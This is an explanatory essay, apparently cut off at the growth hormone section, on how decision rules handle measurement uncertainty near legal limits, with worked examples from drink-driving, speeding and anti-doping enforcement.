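# Who gets the benefit of the doubt when a measurement sits near a legal limit

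## Limits, uncertain readings and three ways to decide

Many laws and technical standards set maximum levels, such as for alcohol in a driver's breath, lead in food or nitrogen oxide in car exhaust. Officials and companies check compliance by measuring, and every measurement has some error. Suppose the legal limit is 100 units and a test returns 103. The true value may be 103, 106 or 98, and 98 is legal. Whoever acts on the reading needs a rule for handling this uncertainty. Lawmakers in some fields give the benefit of the doubt to the party being tested, in others they give it to the authority, and in others they compare the reading directly with the limit. Police forces, doping laboratories, food inspectors, vehicle regulators, employers and drug agencies have all worked under such rules, and AI developers now face the same problem when they test whether a model stays below a dangerous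 level of ability.

The limit here is the value that the true quantity may not exceed, whether it is set by a law, a standard or a company's own policy. The reading is the value the test returns. The regulated party is the person or company whose conduct or product is tested against the limit.

Nobody knows the error in a single reading, since a tester who knew it would correct for it. But a laboratory can find out how large its errors usually are, for example by measuring the same sample many times and checking its instruments against references. It expresses the result as the standard uncertainty, u, which is the standard deviation that describes how far readings may lie from the true value. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two readings in three fall within one u of the true value and about 95% fall within two. Laboratories often report an expanded uncertainty,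 U = ku, where k is called the coverage factor. The usual choice is k = 2, according to *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the main international guide to decisions about whether a measurement meets a limit. The guide is published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body for measurement rules, and specialists know it by its original number, JCGM 106. With u = 5, a laboratory would report the reading above as 103 ± 10, a range with about 95% confidence.

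The range covers only the errors the laboratory has estimated. OIML assumes that the tester has already corrected for every known systematic effect, such as an instrument that always reads high. *Statistical methods* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also counts the variation from sampling, because one apple from a shipment may differ from the next. A laboratory that overlooks either source will state too small a u, and no decision rule that uses this u can correct the error.

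If a tester gets a reading of 103 and knows nothing else about the case, there is a 73% chance that the true value is above 100 and a 27% chance that it is not. A statistician can calculate those figures, but whether 73% is enough to fine somebody, or 27% enough to let a product on to the market, is not a statistical question.

### The three rules

A decision near a limit can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful finding is a decision that the limit was broken when it was not. A missed breach is a decision that lets a real breach pass. (The more common labels are treacherous here. In OIML's vocabulary a "false positive" is a bad item that passes inspection, whereas in medicine a false positive is a healthy patient who tests as ill.)

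To guard against one of these mistakes, the rule-maker sets aside an allowance for measurement error, usually some multiple ku of the standard uncertainty. The three rules differ in what they do with it. For an upper limit L and a reading x:

- Under a proof-of-breach rule, the authority acts only if x − ku > L.
- Under a proof-of-compliance rule, the regulated party passes only if x + ku ≤ L.
- Under a face-value rule, the regulated party passes if x ≤ L, and there is no allowance for either side.

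The first inequality can also be written x > L + ku. An authority may therefore subtract the allowance from each reading, or add it to the limit once and publish the sum as a decision limit, the reading above which it will act. Both methods give the same result, and the legal limit remains L.

Engineers call the three rules guarded rejection, guarded acceptance and simple acceptance. OIML doesn't recommend one over the others, but describes guarded rejection as the usual choice when somebody wants clear evidence of a breach before taking a negative action. It also calls simple acceptance "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of wrong decisions. If the limit is 100, a reading of exactly 100 is equally likely to come from a true value above or below it, so the two sides share the risk equally at that point.

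A face-value rule usually comes with some control on the quality of the measurement. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's national accreditation body for laboratories, gives the example of a vehicle that may weigh at most 2,200 kg. The vehicle passes if the reading is below 2,200 kg and U is no more than 100 kg. Without such a condition, UKAS considers the decision "worthless" because nobody can tell how large the risk of error is, and an accredited laboratory may not report it under its accreditation. The condition narrows the range of readings in which mistakes are likely, but when a reading is right at the limit, the true value is still equally likely to be above or below it.

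### A limit of 100

With L = 100 and u = 5 as before, and k = 1.645, the allowance is 1.645 × 5, or about 8.2. A range of ±2u leaves out about 2.5% of the probability at each end. With a single upper limit, only one end matters, and k is 1.645 because a distance of 1.645u leaves 5% there.

Readings up to 91.8 prove compliance and readings above 108.2 prove a breach, each at 95% confidence. Readings in between, including the 103, prove neither and make up the doubtful zone. A reading of 103 passes under the proof-of-breach rule but fails under the other two.

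The table gives the chance of an adverse result for three regulated parties whose true values are 95, 100 and 105, assuming readings are normally distributed around the true value.

| True value | Proof of breach (adverse above 108.2) | Face value (adverse above 100) | Proof of compliance (adverse above 91.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.4% | 16% | 74% |
| 100 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 105 | 26% | 84% | 99.6% |

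The first two parties comply, one of them only just, so every adverse result in their rows is a wrongful finding. Strictly, a party that fails under the proof-of-compliance rule has only failed to prove that it complies, but the distinction may matter little to a party that is banned or refused a licence. The third party is in breach, and the authority misses the breach 74% of the time under proof of breach, 16% at face value and 0.4% under proof of compliance.

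No decision rule makes both errors rare with this instrument. An authority that switches from requiring proof of breach to requiring proof of compliance cuts missed breaches at 105 from 74% to 0.4%, but raises wrongful findings at 95 from 0.4% to 74%. OIML states that lowering one risk always raises the other when the measuring system and the tested population are fixed. ISO similarly notes in its 2022 standard that anyone who wants few false declarations of conformity must tolerate a large risk that marginally compliant items will fail.

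Better measurement helps by narrowing the doubtful zone. If the laboratory halves u to 2.5, the zone runs only from 95.9 to 104.1. The authority now misses the party at 105 only 36% of the time under proof of breach, and the party at 95 fails only 36% of the time under proof of compliance. The party exactly at 100 still has a 5%, 50% or 95% chance of an adverse result, depending on the rule, because the allowance shrinks in proportion to the error.

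The 5% in the table's middle row is the chance that a party exactly at the limit gets a reading above 108.2. It is not the chance that a party with such a reading is innocent, which also depends on how many of the people or products under test comply in the first place. OIML gives the example of a factory that makes electrical resistors, of which 90 in every 100 meet the specification. The inspector applies a proof-of-compliance rule with a small allowance, a quarter of U. On average, 84 of every 100 resistors pass and only one of those is bad, which benefits the buyer. But 7 of the 16 that fail are good, and the manufacturer bears that loss.

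The size of u is a technical matter, and a laboratory can be right or wrong about it. The size of k, and which side benefits from it, depend on how bad each mistake would be and who would suffer from it. *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) makes this distinction for industry, describing evaluating uncertainty as a technical activity and selecting a decision rule as a business decision about costs. OIML uses the phrase "business or policy decisions", which seems better when the regulated party is a citizen.

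Two of OIML's examples show how much k can vary with the stakes. The first concerns nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use as a growth promoter. Because it occurs naturally in some animals, the rules set a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A screening laboratory working at 95% confidence treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 micrograms per litre. Here k is 1.83 instead of 1.645 because the laboratory estimated its error from only ten samples. A suspect sample leads only to a confirmatory test. The second example is a speeding ticket, which may end in court, so the guide specifies 99.9% confidence. With a limit of 100 km/h and a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%, the police would act from 107 km/h. Changing only the confidence level to 95% would lower that figure to about 103.4 km/h.

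### Allowances already inside the limit

So far the limit has been the value that lawmakers care about, but they can also build an allowance for measurement uncertainty into the limit itself. Suppose they object to any true value above 91.8, know that tests have a standard uncertainty of 5, and write 100 into the law so that no reading over the limit can seriously be disputed. An authority that takes readings at face value is then in effect already applying a proof-of-breach rule to the 91.8 that the lawmakers had in mind.

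If an official who does not know this history subtracts another 8.2 from each reading, the regulated party gets the allowance twice, and the authority acts only on readings above 108.2. A party with a true value of 100, well over the level that worried the lawmakers, then has a 5% chance of an adverse result instead of the 50% the lawmakers intended.

The same accident can happen in the other direction. Lawmakers who think 100 is safe may set the legal limit at 91.8 to allow for measurement error. If the regulated party must then also prove that it meets that limit, it needs a reading of about 83.5 or less, and a party with a harmless true value of 90 will fail nine times in ten.

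To prevent both accidents, ISO's 2022 standard says that those who write a limit should not refer to measurement uncertainty in it, explicitly or implicitly. Many limits are older than this advice, and some rule-makers may have good reasons to ignore it, since a single round number is easy to enforce. In that case they ought at least to say what they have done. UKAS tells laboratories that a standard claiming to have "taken into account" the uncertainty must explain how, for instance by stating the largest uncertainty it permits. To compare whom the doubt favours under different legal regimes, one therefore has to know how each limit was set as well as which decision rule applies.

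Another drawback of building the allowance into the limit is that it doesn't adjust when laboratories improve. An allowance of ku applied to each reading shrinks as they do, but the 8.2 units that lawmakers added or subtracted stay in the statute until the law is amended.

### The party who must supply the proof

Engineering has a default rule for who should get the benefit of the allowance, set out in ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), which engineers know as ISO 14253-1. The standard covers machined parts and measuring equipment. Its third edition, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2023, is still current. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023).

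The principle is that measurement uncertainty "always counts against the party who is verifying". A supplier who wants to show that a part meets the specification needs a reading inside the limit by at least the full allowance, and a customer who wants to show that it fails needs one outside the limit by the same amount. The default confidence is 95% in both cases, which for a single limit gives an allowance of 1.65u, almost the same factor as in the example above. Earlier editions used k = 2, which with L = 100 and u = 5 would have made the doubtful zone run from 90 to 110. The third edition dropped the larger factor because it could raise production costs unnecessarily. Supplier and customer may agree in writing on another level of confidence.

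So a reading of 103 can lead to opposite results, depending on who has the burden of proof. The supplier cannot prove that the part is good, and the customer cannot prove that it is bad, so whichever of them has to prove its case loses. The standard mentions a reseller, who is first a customer and then a supplier. With a reading in the doubtful zone, he can neither return the part to the maker nor show his own buyer that it conforms. The standard suggests that he consider relying on the maker's measurement when he sells the part on.

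ISO's more general standard of 2022 has no such default. It recognises an inconclusive result as a third outcome beside conformity and non-conformity, and expressly gives no rules for what to do next. *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (Williams and Magnusson, 2021), a guide for chemical laboratories that also covers regulatory limits, allows inconclusive results too. A laboratory can report such a result and stop, but a court or licensing office usually has to decide whether the driver keeps the licence. Even if it orders another test, it must decide eventually.

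The machine-shop principle applies only partly to public law. Under it, the party that has to prove something bears the measurement uncertainty. In a sale, the contract and the ordinary roles of buyer and seller already determine which party that is, but between a state and a regulated party, the legislature has to decide this, along with how strong the proof must be. Who takes the measurement matters little. Under ISO 14253-1, a supplier who hires an outside laboratory still bears the uncertainty. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer who tests its own product would have the benefit of the doubt if the law required the authority to prove a breach.

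## Allowances in drink-driving and speeding cases

Drivers suspected of drink-driving or speeding face a criminal charge or a fine, and the state has to prove its case against them. If uncertainty counts against whoever must prove the case, police and prosecutors should act only when a reading exceeds the limit by more than the allowance for measurement error. In Europe they mostly do, but the allowance may be built into a prosecution policy, a laboratory's report, a calibration rule or the limit itself, and police sometimes add leniency unrelated to measurement error.

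### Breath tests in England and Wales

The limit in England and Wales is 35 micrograms (µg) of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath. A roadside test only screens drivers. For evidence, the suspect breathes twice into a more accurate instrument, usually at a police station. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, only the lower reading counts. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) makes a further concession by not prosecuting drivers whose level is below 40 µg, according to *Road Traffic*, its guidance on drink and drug driving. This policy follows a Home Office circular of 1983, the year British police began using breath readings as evidence.

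The legal limit is 35, and the CPS applies a proof-of-breach rule with a decision limit of 40. Parliament enacted the legal limit and the use of the lower reading, but the decision limit is only policy. A driver with a reading of 37 therefore has no defence in the Act, and officials could lower the decision limit without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

Whether 5 µg is a sensible allowance depends on how far the instruments can err. *A Guide to Type Approval Procedures for Evidential Breath Alcohol Analysis Instruments* (Home Office, 2013) allows an instrument in service to read at most 2 µg too high or 3 µg too low at levels up to 50 µg. When testers measure the same gas repeatedly, the standard deviation of the readings may not exceed about 0.67 µg, a third of the 2 µg error permitted for a new instrument. The instrument rounds down, so 39.9 µg appears as 39 µg.

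The instrument checks its calibration at the limit before and after the suspect's two breaths, and it gives no result unless the check returns between 32.0 and 37.9 µg. An instrument at the top of that range has drifted beyond its permitted error but can still produce evidence. If prosecutors took readings at face value, that instrument could put a driver with a true level of 34 µg over the limit, but the same error would leave the driver's reading well below 40 µg.

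The allowance is more than seven times the 0.67 µg standard deviation, but that figure comes from a test gas, which doesn't vary as human breath does. Much of the uncertainty comes from the breath sample, so laboratory tests of the instrument don't measure it. The Home Office lets a suspect's two readings differ by 15% of the lower one or by 5 µg, whichever is greater, so readings of 40 and 46 µg count as a valid result of 40.

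Taking the lower reading helps the driver even without the 5 µg allowance. If the errors in the two breaths are independent, a driver exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of reading above it on each breath but only a 25% chance on both. If a common cause, such as bad calibration, makes both readings too high, the second breath gives little protection.

Suppose a single breath reading has a standard uncertainty of 2 µg. A driver with a true level of 35 has a 0.6% chance of reaching 40 on one breath and, if the errors are independent, about a 1 in 26,000 chance of reaching it on both. A driver with a true level of 38 is over the limit but escapes prosecution more than 97% of the time. Other road users bear the risk from those missed breaches. A breath level of 40 µg corresponds to about 91 milligrams (mg) in 100 ml of blood, using the ratio between the British breath and blood limits. *Proposed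 changes to penalties for motoring offences* (Department for Transport, 2026) cites a review that estimated that drivers with levels between 80 and 100 mg were 11 times as likely to die in a crash as sober drivers.

Some errors exceed the allowance. In the Home Office's tests, an instrument may add up to 10 µg to its alcohol reading, twice the allowance, when the sample also contains 75 µg of acetone, which can occur in human breath. The instrument may instead give no result and report an interfering substance. An officer who has reasonable cause to think a breath result is unreliable can require a blood sample. Until 2015, drivers with readings of up to 50 µg could also insist on replacing the breath sample.

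### Blood tests and the effect of a lower limit

The limit for blood is 80 mg of alcohol in 100 ml. British forensic laboratories subtract 6 mg from results up to 100 mg and 6% from higher ones, and they certify that the blood contained "not less than" the remainder. A measurement of 86 mg becomes 80 mg, which does not exceed the limit, so a prosecution needs a measurement of about 87 mg. If the standard uncertainty is 2 mg, the 6 mg allowance equals three standard uncertainties, and a driver exactly at the limit has about a one in a thousand chance of being reported above it.

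The laboratory's subtraction and the CPS's decision limit both protect drivers near the legal limit, but only the subtraction lowers the figure the court sees. Under the decision limit, a driver with a breath reading of 41 is prosecuted on 41, not 36. Where the penalty rises with the level, subtraction therefore gives every driver the benefit of the doubt, while a decision limit gives it only to those just over the legal limit.

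Laboratories treat drugs in blood the same way as alcohol, and the level they report already allows for error. The CPS explains that the limits for illegal drugs also include some tolerance for accidental exposure. The two allowances don't overlap, because the tolerance in the limit covers doubt about how a trace of the drug entered the driver's body, not about how much the laboratory found.

The drink-drive limits in England and Wales may fall. In 2026 the Department for Transport asked the public whether they should, without stating a preferred option, and in June it told MPs that it was still considering the responses (UK Parliament, *Driving under Influence*, 2026). Auto Express' *Drink-drivers at double the risk of being breathalysed in December* still gives the blood limit as 80 mg but predicts that the government will "soon" cut it to 50, though neither official statement commits to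 a cut. Scotland cut its limit to 50 mg in 2014, and Northern Ireland plans to do the same, with still lower limits for novice and professional drivers.

If prosecutors and laboratories kept the present fixed allowances, each would become a larger share of the limit:

| Breath limit (µg) / blood limit (mg) | 5 µg as a share of the breath limit | 6 mg as a share of the blood limit |
|---|---|---|
| 35 / 80 (England and Wales) | 14% | 7.5% |
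| 22 / 50 (Scotland) | 23% | 12% |
| 9 / 20 (planned for novices in Northern Ireland) | 56% | 30% |

The rising percentages don't by themselves make the allowance too generous, because lowering a limit doesn't reduce instrument error. The Home Office permits the same error of 2 µg above the true value at 9 µg as at 35 µg, which supports an allowance in fixed units. Still, letting a driver with a limit of 9 µg reach 14 µg before anybody acted would be a large concession, and the Home Office already requires a tighter calibration check at that limit, with a ceiling of 10.9 µg. Somebody would have to choose a new figure for a lower limit anyway, because the CPS policy gives the decision limit as 40 µg, not as the limit plus 5 µg. With a limit of 22 µg, keeping the 5 µg allowance would mean prosecuting from 27 µg, and keeping the 14% allowance would mean prosecuting from about 25 µg.

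Italy's draft highway code would have officers subtract 2% from every breath reading and record the subtraction, as O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *New Highway Code, alcohol behind the wheel*. The limit would stay at 0.5 grams per litre of blood, so a reading of 0.51 would become 0.4998, just under the limit. The draft was still before the Council of State and parliamentary committees in December 2026. A 2% deduction gives 95% confidence only if the standard uncertainty is about 1.2% of the reading. At a comparable level, a British instrument may read too high by 2 µg in 22, or 9%. Unless Italian instruments are much better than the British specification requires, the proposed deduction will cover only a small part of the likely error.

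### German and Swedish margins

German criminal law punishes people who drive when alcohol has made them unfit, but the statute gives no figure. The courts treat a driver with at least 1.1 grams of alcohol per kilogram of blood (1.1‰) as unfit, however well he drove. The Federal Court of Justice set this threshold in 1990 by adding 0.1‰ for measurement error to 1.0‰, the level at which it considered every driver unfit.

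This allowance is built into the limit, and the judges could revise it because they had said how large it was. Their 1966 limit was 1.3‰, made up of 1.1 for unfitness and 0.2 for error. They did not change it until a new judgment in 1990, 24 years later. They then lowered the unfitness part because traffic had become more demanding and the error part because laboratories had become more accurate.

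The 0.1‰ allowance equals three standard uncertainties if a laboratory's standard uncertainty is about 0.033‰, or 3% of the reading at the limit. The confidence would then be about 99.9%, as for British blood tests. German courts compare the laboratory's result directly with 1.1‰, because subtracting another 0.1‰ would give the driver the allowance twice.

Germany has a separate regulatory limit for breath tests of 0.25 mg of alcohol per litre of breath. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice held that readings from an approved and properly calibrated instrument need no general deduction, because the legislature had already considered measurement error when it set the limit. Someone who saw only that readings are compared directly with 0.25 would classify this as a face-value rule.

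In Sweden, where the basic limit is only 0.2‰, the forensic laboratory subtracts the allowance from the average of repeated blood analyses. It aims for roughly 99.9% confidence that the true level is no lower than the reported one, which means subtracting about 3.1 standard uncertainties if the errors are normally distributed. This is stricter than the 95% engineers use when checking machine parts, because convicting a driver in these countries requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

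### Instrument error and leniency in speed enforcement

British police chiefs advise officers to act on speeding from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph where the limit is 30 and 79 mph where it is 70. Their guideline lists the measuring device's tolerance separately, as 2 mph for most limits and 3 mph for a limit of 70. That tolerance therefore accounts for only 2 of the 5 mph allowed at a limit of 30 and 3 of the 9 mph allowed at 70. The rest is leniency, which may spare drivers a penalty for a moment's inattention and spare the police many minor cases. The whole allowance is policy, so an officer may act at a lower speed, and a driver at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone has still broken the law.

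Germany and France base their speeding deductions on the errors that their technical rules permit in speed meters. German authorities subtract 3 km/h from readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher ones, as the courts require. For fixed cameras, French authorities subtract 5 km/h from readings up to 100 km/h and 5% from higher ones. They subtract twice as much for cameras in moving vehicles. In both countries the driver's penalty depends on the reduced speed. Officials may separately decide not to pursue small offences, but drivers cannot demand this.

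Deducting the largest permitted error ensures that the reduced speed is no higher than the true speed, provided the instrument is within its tolerance. If it is out of tolerance, the deduction may be too small, and regular calibration has to catch the fault. This kind of deduction does not correspond to any particular confidence level. The radar in OIML's speeding example needed a deduction of about 7 km/h for 99.9% confidence. Germany's 3 km/h deduction gives the same confidence only if the standard uncertainty u is a little under 1 km/h.

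A deduction of this kind would not have helped the drivers whom faulty cameras caught on English motorways. The cameras enforced variable limits and sometimes failed to register a rapid change in the displayed limit. An allowance of 5 or 9 mph covers errors in the measured speed, but these cameras compared the speed with a limit that could be wrong by 10 or 20 mph. An independent review found 2,650 wrongful activations by 154 cameras between 2021 and 2025, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused* (2026). The fault affected fewer than 0.1% of activations, and the reviewer thought it might have gone undetected without one driver's dashcam footage.

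The Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, the status that makes their data easier to admit in court. According to Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*, a minister explained that the government would not accept even "a hypothetical risk" of incorrect prosecutions. That may be a reasonable response to a known software fault, but taken literally it would end speed enforcement, because every decision limit leaves some chance of a wrongful finding.

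### Undisclosed uncertainty in American courts

Most American states set the limit for drivers at 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 ml of blood or 210 litres of breath, and prosecutors there generally present the reading without deducting an allowance for measurement uncertainty. Defence lawyers have asked courts to exclude readings when the laboratory does not disclose that uncertainty.

In *State v. Fausto* (2010), a panel of district court judges in King County, Washington, refused to admit breath results unless the state also supplied their uncertainty. In *People v. Jabrocki* (2011), a Michigan district court excluded a blood result because the state police laboratory had not reported its uncertainty. The state could comply with either ruling by disclosing the range, even one that extended below 0.08, and leaving the jury to decide whether it had proved its case. Neither court told prosecutors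 to subtract anything from the result.

Disclosing the uncertainty of a reading can matter a good deal. If a driver's reading is 0.082, a juror who hears only that number will probably think the driver was over the limit of 0.08. But if the standard uncertainty is 0.003 and there is no other evidence, the chance that the true value was below the limit is about 25%.

These were trial court orders and did not bind other courts. In 2013 the Washington Court of Appeals held the opposite, that breath results are admissible without a stated range. The defence may still question the uncertainty at trial, but it then affects only the weight the jury gives the result. This moves the burden of raising the issue to the driver, who may need an expert to do so. In *State v. Boehmer* (1980), a Hawaii court had gone much further than *Fausto*. It overturned convictions because the readings no longer reached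 the limit once they were reduced by the test's margin of error. This is a proof-of-breach rule, which courts that only require disclosure have not adopted.

### Drivers who treat the tolerance as the limit

A common objection to published allowances is that people will exploit them. If everyone knows that the police act from 35 mph, drivers will aim for 34, and an allowance meant to cover errors will raise the speed of traffic. To exploit an allowance, a driver has to know the decision limit and be able to tell how close he is to it.

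Callow (2014), in *The Drink- and Drug-Driving Offences and the Criminal Law Paradigm*, reviewed the literature, carried out her own study and concluded that most drivers do not understand the drink-drive limit, although it is scientifically precise. People who don't know how many drinks would take them to 35 µg are unlikely to be drinking up to 39. Some may have a vague idea that the police allow a bit extra, but the CPS's concession can hardly have much influence on how much they drink.

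Speeding is different because the British guideline is public and every car has a speedometer. International vehicle rules forbid speedometers from showing less than the true speed but let them show up to 10% plus 4 km/h more. At a true 34 mph, the dial may show anything from 34 to about 40. A driver who keeps the needle at 34 will therefore often be going slower than that, and using only part of the margin the police allow.

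British traffic counts regularly show about half of cars exceeding a 30 mph limit on free-flowing roads. This fits the objection, but drivers who had never heard of the guideline could also be speeding because they think 33 mph is safe. Better evidence would be a cluster of speeds just below 35 mph, or a fall in speeds after the police lowered the threshold and changed nothing else. The Australian state of Victoria reduced its camera tolerance in the early 2000s, and crashes fell. But it also increased camera hours and publicity in the same period, so the result doesn't show how much the lower tolerance mattered.

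Even if the objection is right about speed, it is mainly an objection to the leniency police show beyond the allowance for device error. British police could act from 33 mph in a 30 mph zone and still allow the full 2 mph for the device. If they removed the device allowance too, they would start to penalise drivers who had kept to the limit. If a government thinks people still drive too fast when the allowance covers only device error, it can lower the limit and keep the same protection against faulty readings.

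## Decision limits in anti-doping tests

Anti-doping laboratories allow for measurement error much as British forensic laboratories do with drivers' blood, but only for a few substances. For most banned drugs, an athlete commits a violation if the laboratory finds any amount.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code and accredits the testing laboratories. Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien (2023), in *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances in the world anti-doping program*, describe the Code's basic principle as strict liability, meaning that a banned substance in a sample is normally a violation, whatever the quantity and whether or not the athlete meant to take it. The main exception is for threshold substances, which athletes may have in their urine up to a stated concentration. WADA's document on decision limits covers eight of them: the asthma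 drugs salbutamol and formoterol, the stimulants cathine, ephedrine, methylephedrine and pseudoephedrine, morphine, and carboxy-THC, which the body makes from cannabis.

Some substances need a threshold because their presence alone doesn't prove doping. Athletes may use a salbutamol inhaler up to a maximum dose, and morphine in urine can come from codeine, which is permitted. Human growth hormone needs a limit because every athlete's body produces it. A synthetic steroid, by contrast, has no permitted use and doesn't occur naturally, so it needs no threshold. A trace may also be all that remains of a large dose taken weeks earlier.

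More than 30 substances without a threshold now have a minimum reporting level, below which laboratories shouldn't report a finding. WADA set such levels for six diuretics in 2021 after the drugs were found as contaminants in ordinary medicines. Laboratories allow a margin for error here too, reporting a finding only if the sample gives a stronger signal than a reference sample at 120% of the level.

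### From threshold to decision limit

For a threshold substance, the threshold T is the limit. WADA (2020) calculates the decision limit (DL) by adding an allowance based on the largest standard uncertainty a laboratory may have:

DL = T + 1.645 × u_max, rounded up to two significant figures.

This is a proof-of-breach rule with one-sided 95% confidence, so it uses the same factor as the earlier example with a limit of 100. For salbutamol, T is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml) and u_max is 10% of that, or 100 ng/ml. Adding the allowance of 164.5 gives 1,164.5, which WADA rounds up to 1,200. For pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold remedies, T is 150 micrograms per millilitre (µg/ml) and u_max is 5%, or 7.5. The sum is 162.3, which WADA rounds up to 170.

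The last column of the table gives the chance that an athlete exactly at the threshold gets a reading above the decision limit in a laboratory with the largest permitted uncertainty.

| Substance | Threshold | u_max | T + 1.645 u_max | Decision limit | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salbutamol (ng/ml) | 1,000 | 100 | 1,164.5 | 1,200 | 2.3% |
| Formoterol (ng/ml) | 40 | 6 | 49.9 | 50 | 4.8% |
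| Carboxy-THC (ng/ml) | 150 | 15 | 174.7 | 180 | 2.3% |
| Morphine (µg/ml) | 1 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 2.3% |
| Cathine (µg/ml) | 5 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 6 | 2.3% |
| Ephedrine, methylephedrine (µg/ml) | 10 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Pseudoephedrine (µg/ml) | 150 | 7.5 | 162.3 | 170 | 0.4% |

These figures are from the document's 2021 edition. A 2022 edition replaced it, and German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* still lists the 2022 edition as current in 2026. According to LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022*, the revision dealt with how laboratories report threshold substances that they find together with certain others.

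Rounding up gives athletes more protection than the nominal 95%, and much more for pseudoephedrine. The laboratory also averages three measurements and drops the surplus digits without rounding, so an ephedrine result of 11.208 counts as 11.2. A result equal to the decision limit is negative.

If a reading falls between the threshold and the decision limit, the laboratory reports it as negative but advises the sports authority to consider it when planning future tests. The authority therefore cannot convict an athlete on such a reading, but it may test the athlete again sooner. The police could hardly follow up a breath-alcohol reading of 38 µg in this way, because a driver's level next month has little to do with his level tonight.

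WADA also guards against allowing for uncertainty twice. An ephedrine reading of 11.2 µg/ml with a standard uncertainty of 3.6% has an expanded uncertainty of about 0.8 µg/ml, so the range runs from 10.4 to 12.0. This range should be compared with the threshold of 10, which all of it exceeds. Its lower end is below the decision limit of 11, but that limit already includes the allowance for uncertainty.

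If a sample contains a banned diuretic or other masking agent, any concentration of salbutamol or formoterol leads to an adverse finding unless the athlete has a medical exemption for that drug. The usual threshold doesn't apply because diuretics dilute urine, so a low concentration no longer shows that the athlete took a low dose.

### The same uncertainty for every laboratory

A laboratory must estimate its own standard uncertainty and show that it is no larger than u_max, but it may not use its own estimate to set the decision limit. WADA's rule keeps decisions consistent between laboratories. If each laboratory used its own estimate, one with an uncertainty of 5% would report salbutamol from about 1,082 ng/ml and one with 10% from about 1,165. Whether an athlete's reading of 1,120 was reported would then depend on where the sample was sent. The common figure also removes any reason for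 a laboratory to misstate its uncertainty to move the limit.

WADA mostly derives u_max from proficiency tests, in which it sends samples to the accredited laboratories and measures how far their results differ. It describes the values as conservative, meaning that most laboratories should have a smaller uncertainty. For salbutamol, an athlete exactly at the threshold has a 1 in 44 chance of an adverse finding in a laboratory with the maximum permitted uncertainty, and about a 1 in 30,000 chance in one with an uncertainty of 50 ng/ml.

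The drawback is that better measurement doesn't catch more athletes who are slightly over the threshold. An athlete with a true level of 1,100 ng/ml has a 16% chance of testing above 1,200 in the worst permitted laboratory but only a 2% chance in the better one. WADA could catch some of these athletes by lowering u_max as laboratories improve, and its rules allow it to revise u_max when new proficiency results come in.

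### Urine density and the Froome case

A dehydrated athlete produces concentrated urine, in which the same amount of a drug gives a higher reading. WADA therefore raises the decision limit when the sample's specific gravity, its density relative to water, is above 1.018. The laboratory adds 0.002 to the specific gravity to allow for measurement uncertainty, subtracts 1, and divides by 0.020, the corresponding figure for a normally hydrated person, then multiplies the decision limit by the result.

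For a sample with a specific gravity of 1.022, the correction factor is 0.024/0.020, or 1.2, which raises the decision limit for carboxy-THC from 180 to 216 ng/ml. In an example from WADA, a reading of 216.7 counts as 216, so the result is negative. The correction works only in the athlete's favour, because dilute urine doesn't lower the limit.

The best-known dispute over a threshold concerned the British cyclist Chris Froome, who gave a urine sample in September 2017 during the Vuelta a España, which he won. The reported salbutamol reading was 2,000 ng/ml, twice the threshold. Froome has asthma and said that he had stayed within the permitted dose. Press reports later put the figure at 1,429 ng/ml after correction for urine density. This implies a correction factor of 1.4, or a specific gravity of about 1.026 under the present formula. Leaving the reading at 2,000 ng/ml and raising the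 decision limit by the same factor, to 1,680 ng/ml, is equivalent.

Either way, Froome was about 19% over. His reading was more than four standard uncertainties above the adjusted threshold of 1,400, even assuming the largest uncertainty WADA permits, so laboratory error was a very unlikely explanation. His defence relied on a different source of doubt, which the allowance doesn't cover. The rule is meant to limit how much salbutamol an athlete inhales, but the laboratory measures its concentration in urine, and the same dose can produce quite different concentrations in different people or in the same person on different days.

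The rules required the athlete to resolve that second doubt. An athlete over the limit could avoid a violation by showing, in a controlled study, that a permitted dose had produced the result. Froome did no such study, and WADA accepted that one would not have been practicable because a study could not recreate his condition late in a long race. WADA also accepted that the reading was not inconsistent with a permitted dose. In July 2018 the International Cycling Union closed the case without a sanction, and WADA did not appeal.

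This outcome was lenient by the standards of earlier cases. The Norwegian skier Martin Johnsrud Sundby exceeded the salbutamol limit at two races in 2014 and 2015 after using a nebuliser, and argued that only the part of the dose that reached his lungs should count. The International Ski Federation cleared him, but WADA appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which annulled his results in both races. WADA later tightened the dosing rule. According to its *Summary of major modifications 2022*, the limit on inhaled salbutamol changed from 800 micrograms in twelve hours to 600 in eight, to reduce the risk of an adverse finding after several doses at once. The daily maximum stayed at 1,600 micrograms.

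### Growth hormone and the Veerpalu case

WADA chose a threshold for salbutamol and added an allowance for laboratory error, but for growth hormone it had to work out from data how high a clean athlete's result could be. The pituitary gland makes several forms of the hormone, whereas the synthetic drug consists of one. An injection therefore changes the ratio between the forms, which the test measures with two separate kits. WADA derived the decision limits from the ratios in a reference group of athletes. It adds no separate allowance for laboratory error because the group's measurements already include that error (WADA, 2019).

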